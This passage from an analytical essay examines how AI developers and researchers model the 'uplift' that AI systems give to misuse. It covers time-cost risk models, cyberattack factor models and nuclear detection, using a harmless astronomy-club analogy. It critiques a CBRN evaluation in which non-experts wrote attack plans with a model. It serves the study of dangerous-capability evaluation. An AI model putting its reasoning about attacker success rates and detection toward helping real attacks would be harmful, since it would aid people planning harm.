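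Both companies' definitions also leave a gap for a model that helps biology PhDs create a known threat but gives little help to people with only a first degree. Such a model would not clearly reach either company's lower threshold, which concerns people with less training, or the higher one, which concerns new threats or state programmes. By Righetti's figures, PhDs would make most of the attempts today. The gap matters less if models can soon help people with a first degree too, because the safeguards for that threshold would also restrict PhDs.

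OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's assessments can't definitively predict misuse and rest on assumptions that are hard to test. The High threshold also doesn't specify how many people a model has to help, so a model could reach it by adding either 10,000 or a million people to the pool of those who could attempt the project.

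## Putting saved effort into a risk estimate

The harm a company should expect depends on the size of the pool, how many people start, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Saved weeks matter because more people will finish a shorter project before they give up.

### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues turn saved time into risk with what they call an uplift model. It covers novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. In this model, an attempt is one novice's whole project. Two curves describe these attempts:

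- The time-cost curve, p(t), is the probability that a project succeeds if the actor spends time t on it.
- The willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), shows how the time that actors are prepared to spend before giving up is spread among them. They pay in time, not money.

The yearly risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a success. The integral is the average chance of success. To find it, multiply the chance of success after each length of time by the share of actors who give up at that point, then add up the results. An AI system changes p(t), because people reach the same chance of success sooner. Uplift is the risk with the AI system minus the risk without it.

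The paper's equation for the risk without AI contains the time-cost curve for people who have an AI system with no safeguards. This seems to be a misprint, because the paper also defines a curve for people without AI, which appears in none of its equations. As printed, the equation would make the uplift from a system without safeguards zero, however much the system helped.

The model represents safeguards only as added time. If people need extra hours to get answers from a protected system, each chance of success comes later. If the delay equals the time the system saves, the uplift is zero.

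### Clubs that give up

Suppose 100 astronomy clubs start a project to build a spectrograph each year. Half of them give up after 18 weeks, 30% after 26 weeks and 20% after 52 weeks. The AI system lets building start after 10 weeks instead of 14, so the clubs that give up after 18 weeks have time for two building attempts instead of one. As before, the system also raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.25.

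| Clubs give up after | Share of clubs | Building attempts, without and with AI | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 weeks | 50% | 1 and 2 | 20% | 44% |
| 26 weeks | 30% | 3 and 4 | 49% | 68% |
| 52 weeks | 20% | 9 and 10 | 87% | 94% |
| Average | | | 42% | 61% |

A spectrograph does no damage, so D can stand for one finished instrument. The clubs finish about 42 instruments a year without the AI system and 61 with it. That is an uplift of 19 instruments, or a factor of 1.46. The least patient clubs account for about 12 of the extra 19.

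Faster planning matters more than better building here. The average chance of success would be 54% if the system only shortened the planning, and 48% if it only improved the building attempts.

The factor of 1.46 depends heavily on how long the clubs keep trying. If every club kept going for 52 weeks, the factor would be 1.09, because almost all of them would succeed without the system. If they all gave up after 18 weeks, it would be 2.19. A club that gives up after 15 weeks has a 25% chance of success with the system but none without it, because its first building attempt would then end in week 18. The expected length of the project falls from 34 weeks to 26 in every case, so we cannot determine the change in risk from a timing study alone.

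Using only three giving-up times also makes the result change in jumps. Suppose the AI system saves planning time but doesn't improve the building attempts. Saving 3 weeks then raises the average chance of success by only half a percentage point, because a second building attempt would end in week 19, just after the least patient clubs give up. Saving 4 weeks raises the average chance by nearly 12 points.

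A smoother distribution avoids these jumps. If 2.8% of the remaining clubs gave up each week, the average chance of success without AI would again be 42%, but the full AI system would raise it only to 51%, a factor of 1.21. Two distributions that look equally reasonable and fit the same success rate without AI therefore give increases of 46% and 21%. Clymer and colleagues would take the distribution from a survey of experts, who have few past cases to learn from. Running the model with several distributions and publishing all the results would be sensible.

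### Savings that the model leaves out

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. Several of the assumptions are doubtful for planning uplift.

In the model, AI affects risk only through the time a project takes. But some clubs run out of money before they would otherwise give up. With the costs used earlier, a club with $10,000 can afford one building attempt without the AI system and three with it, because the system replaces most of the specialists' fees for planning. Its chance of success rises from 20% to 58%, a factor of 2.9. If the club is prepared to spend 26 weeks, the time-only model gives a factor of 1.4. To include money, a modeller can count how many building attempts fit within both the club's budget and the time it is willing to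 spend.

People may also stop for reasons other than time or money. If a club gives up after three failures, however long they took, only better building attempts will help it, not faster planning.

The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, but an easier project may attract more people. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* describes a similar effect for people who want to acquire a dangerous AI capability, more of whom have a reason to pay for it as the cost falls. The analogy is loose because RAND's model covers the cost of getting the AI, not of using it to do harm.

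If the AI system prompts another 30 clubs to start, and all of them give up after 18 weeks, the clubs finish 74 instruments a year instead of 61, which is 1.77 times the number without AI. To be conservative, a developer could assume the highest plausible number of attempts with AI. This is consistent with the model if the risk without AI is still calculated from the old number of attempts.

Whether attempts are independent affects the chance of at least one success, but not the expected number of successes. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of success, the expected number is 1 in either case. The chance of at least one success is 63% if their results are independent, but only 1% if they all follow the same plan and it works for all or none of them. A government that fears a single catastrophe should therefore care whether attempts are independent.

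The average does change if one person's result affects other people's chances. A club that publishes a working design helps every later club. An attack may have the opposite effect if it leads police to watch suppliers more closely.

The formula also uses one time-cost curve for everyone, although patient people may be more skilled or make better use of AI. The average chance of success would rise from 42% to 44% if only the 52-week clubs learned to use the AI system properly, but to 54% if only the 18-week clubs did. A trial could check this by asking participants beforehand how long they would persist with a project of their own, then comparing how much AI helped those who gave different answers.

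### The chance of being noticed

A shorter project also leaves less time for someone to discover it. Suppose the club wants to keep its design secret until it wins the prize, and a rival has a 2% chance of hearing about it each week. The chance of keeping the secret for 34 weeks is 0.98³⁴, or 50%. For 26 weeks it is 59%, or 1.18 times as high.

Multiplying this by the earlier factor of 1.46 gives 1.72, which overstates how much AI raises the chance of success, because the system cannot cut eight weeks from the exposure of a club that would have given up after 18 weeks anyway. A club counts as successful only if it finishes before it gives up and before a rival notices. By that measure, the average chance of success rises from 26% to 42%, a factor of 1.59.

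Monitoring by the company that runs the AI system could cancel the benefit of finishing sooner. If monitoring raises the weekly chance of discovery above about 2.6%, the 26-week project is more likely to be discovered than the 34-week project was.

A constant weekly chance of discovery is also a simplification. If the rival can learn of the design only from the supplier, the chance depends on how often the club orders parts. Faster planning then doesn't help the club stay hidden, but fewer failed building attempts do.

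### Counting one saving twice

Evaluators can easily count the same saving twice, once as a higher chance of success and again as a larger pool of capable clubs. Suppose an evaluator counts a club as capable if it has at least a 40% chance of finishing before it gives up. Only the 26-week and 52-week clubs meet this standard without AI, but all of them do with AI, so the pool doubles from 50 to 100. If the evaluator multiplies the 42 instruments by 2 for the larger pool and by 1.46 for the higher chance of success, the forecast is 123 instruments a year from 100 clubs.

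The 18-week clubs were already among the 100 that start each year, so it is a mistake to treat them as newcomers. An evaluator can avoid this by listing which clubs start with and without AI, and giving each club one chance of success. The pool then grows only if a club starts that would not have started without AI.

Saved time can cause the same problem. If a project takes 26 weeks instead of 34, a group that works all year can complete 2 projects instead of about 1.5. But if the group uses the saved weeks for another building attempt, it cannot also use them to start its next project.

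### Cyberattacks and nuclear programmes

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of whole attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. The models have no time-cost curve, so any time AI saves attackers has to be entered as a change in one of the four factors, such as more attempts a year.

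Murray and colleagues separate three kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is the increase in the number of attacks, efficacy uplift is the increase in their chance of success, and target uplift is the increase in attackers' ability to attack larger, better-defended victims. They give formulas for the first two but not for target uplift. With the 30 extra clubs, volume uplift is 1.3 and efficacy uplift is 1.36, because the impatient newcomers lower the average chance of success. Multiplying 1.3 by 1.36 gives the total increase of 1.77.

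An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. A planning assistant that helps a little at every step could therefore matter more than a tool that solves one step completely. If a project has ten steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole project works 35% of the time. Raising every step to 95% raises the project's chance of success to 60%, while making one step certain raises it only to 39%.

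These models also include a safeguard against counting the same failures twice. Attackers cannot begin some attacks until they have gathered information and prepared their tools. Anyone who fails at those steps never launches an attack, so the number of attempts already excludes them. For these attacks, Murray and colleagues therefore sometimes set the chance of success at those steps to 100%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general procedure behind the models. Researchers first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how each factor in that estimate would change at different scores on AI tests. A computer repeatedly draws a possible value for each factor and multiplies the values together, which gives a range for the total risk.

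For seven of the nine attacks, the modelled risk was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. No single factor explained the increases across all the attacks. For the other two, the estimated risk fell. This may partly be an artefact of using AI systems in the role of experts to make these estimates, as they sometimes gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those used for the risk without AI. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average, even if nobody thinks AI makes attackers less capable. Researchers should therefore estimate both conditions in the same way.

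In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) similarly multiply attack volume, chance of success and harm per success. Their general formula lets AI change any of the three, but their main calculation holds harm per success fixed. They describe their volume assumptions as cautious but say the model is not cautious in every respect, because it already includes a gain in the success rate.

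People who assess the risk that a state will secretly build nuclear weapons already ask how long the programme would take and how much it would cost. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) also models the chance of detection. Its measure of risk is

R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) (1 − d(t)) dt

where λ(t) is the rate at which secret attempts occur, d(t) is the chance of detecting one and T is the period that policymakers are planning for. The paper describes R as a probability, but the formula gives the expected number of undetected attempts. With 0.2 attempts a year and a 50% chance of detection, R reaches 2 after 20 years. If attempts occur independently, the probability of at least one undetected attempt is then 1 − e⁻², or 86%.

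Shortening a weapons programme changes nothing in this formula unless the modeller also changes λ or d, because T is not the programme's length. Yet a shorter programme could be much less likely to be detected. The paper assumes that inspectors aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. Suppose they had a 90% chance of detecting a programme over three years, with the same chance each year. If AI cut the programme to two years, its chance of escaping detection would more than double, from 10% to 22%.

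### Precise answers from guessed inputs

Raman and colleagues object that estimates of rare catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. They recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety.

Multiplying uncertain estimates widens the range of the result. Suppose a model multiplies four factors, and experts think each could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the product could be about nine times too high or too low. For an estimate of 10 attacks a year, the range would be about 1 to 90.

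Experts can also disagree by this much. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to estimate the factors for one attack, ransomware against small businesses. They expected much larger increases in risk from AI than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is a problem for risk estimates because harm depends directly on those quantities.

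Clymer and colleagues accept much of the objection. They call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They advise caution when the conclusion depends on the model's details. Cautious inputs can help, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and needlessly burden companies. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the paper's authors worked, links to an interactive version of the model that lets people see how their own guesses change the result.

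Murray and colleagues also defend publishing numbers because separate numbers for each factor show where experts disagree. If two experts both call a risk "high", they may not notice that one expects many weak attacks and the other a few damaging ones. But Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

This defence works best for comparisons. In the model by Clymer and colleagues, the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of the ratio between the risk with AI and the risk without it. The clubs' ratio would be 1.46 whether 10 or 10,000 of them started each year. The ratio still depends on how long the clubs keep trying. If 30% gave up after 18 weeks, 30% after 26 and 40% after 52, it would be 1.29. If the shares were 70%, 20% and 10%, it would be 1.66. All three ratios are above 1, so a researcher could reasonably report that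 the AI system helps.

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is harder because it requires an estimate of the absolute amount of harm. In their cyber estimate, Anterola and colleagues start from $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year without AI, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of their other inputs are their own judgements. They calculate that to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them. If only the estimate of cybercrime damage changes, that figure is 7.5% at the low end of the range and 0.75% at the high end. Their conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year holds across the whole range.

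Anterola and colleagues therefore leave the dollar figures out of their lowest proposed threshold. A model crosses it if its success rate at completing a whole simulated network attack is above zero. This is easier to check than an estimate of worldwide damage, but it tests the model working alone, so it could miss planning uplift. For biological risks, they conclude that the evidence is too limited to set a numerical threshold.

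### What an inability argument must show

An inability argument that accounts for planning uplift needs an upper limit on how much effort the AI system could save. Suppose a trial estimates that a new system saves the clubs 1 week of planning, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 week lost to 3 weeks saved. The developer should enter 3 weeks into the risk model, not zero, and check whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

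If 2.8% of clubs give up each week, saving 3 weeks raises the average chance of success by 9%. If 10% give up each week, it rises by 37%. The developer therefore needs a cautious estimate of how many clubs give up each week, as well as a limit on the time saved. It also needs limits on other savings, such as money and failed building attempts, because a system that saves no time may still save money.

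The trials so far would not provide a very low upper limit. The eight-week biology trial could not rule out a 2.6-fold increase in the success rate. Anyone basing an inability argument on that result would have to explain why such an increase would be acceptable. It might be acceptable if very few people attempt the project and almost all of them fail.

The other version of the argument relies on a limiting step that planning help doesn't change. Suppose the club's last adjustment needs a steady hand, which advice can't improve, so a building attempt works only 2% of the time with or without AI. Faster planning still gives the clubs an extra attempt, which raises their average chance of success from 6% to 8%. A limiting step may therefore keep successes rare even when the uplift is above zero.

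To test whether a step is limiting, researchers could use the extra group suggested earlier for the biology trial, which would work from a correct plan written by specialists. But even if all 77 people in a small trial failed, the true success rate could be as high as 3.8% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 people with no successes.

The step must also be hard to avoid. The ready-aligned module described earlier would remove the need for a steady hand, or a club could hire someone to make the adjustment. If the AI system can suggest alternatives like these, the step is no longer limiting. The developer should ask specialists to look for alternatives, preferably with the AI system's help, and repeat the search for each new model. The developer should also test diagnosis separately, because a system that explains failures might help with the step even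 if a written plan does not.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out in advance who counts as a non-expert, which parts of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack a study must cover, and what improvement over public tools counts as "material" uplift. The improvement must be both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

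They tested the framework in a study of non-experts writing attack plans, with three groups:

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plans with internet search | Revises the plan with the AI model |
| Control only | Plans with internet search | Takes no part |
| Treatment only | Plans with the AI model | Takes no part |

Specialists who didn't know which group had written a plan rated its accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Gupta and colleagues use "generative uplift" for the benefit of having the model from the start and "revisionist uplift" for the benefit of using it to improve an existing plan. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans. The study tested a model before its release and informed decisions about safeguards, so the findings don't describe the model the public received.

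The measure of revisionist uplift doesn't separate the model's help from the effect of extra time. It compares the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans, but no group spends a second day revising without the model. In the earlier grading example, a club member working alone improves a plan from 4 points to 5 between hours 5 and 10. If another member spends those hours revising a 4-point plan with AI and reaches 6, the measure shows a gain of 2 points, although 1 of them would have come from the extra time.

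The framework is better suited to warning of a risk than to arguing that an AI model is incapable of posing one. This is because, in the chemical, biological and nuclear domains, a result below the standard for material uplift does not set an upper limit on the uplift.

Gupta and colleagues say that AI may reduce the time a non-expert needs, but their ratings measure the quality of plans, not the time saved. Still, the likelihood ratings are closer to a risk model's inputs than grades would be. If a specialist gives a plan produced in one day a 5% chance of success, that estimate is one rough point on a time-cost curve. Researchers could add points by collecting plans from both groups after one, three and ten days and asking the same specialists to rate them.
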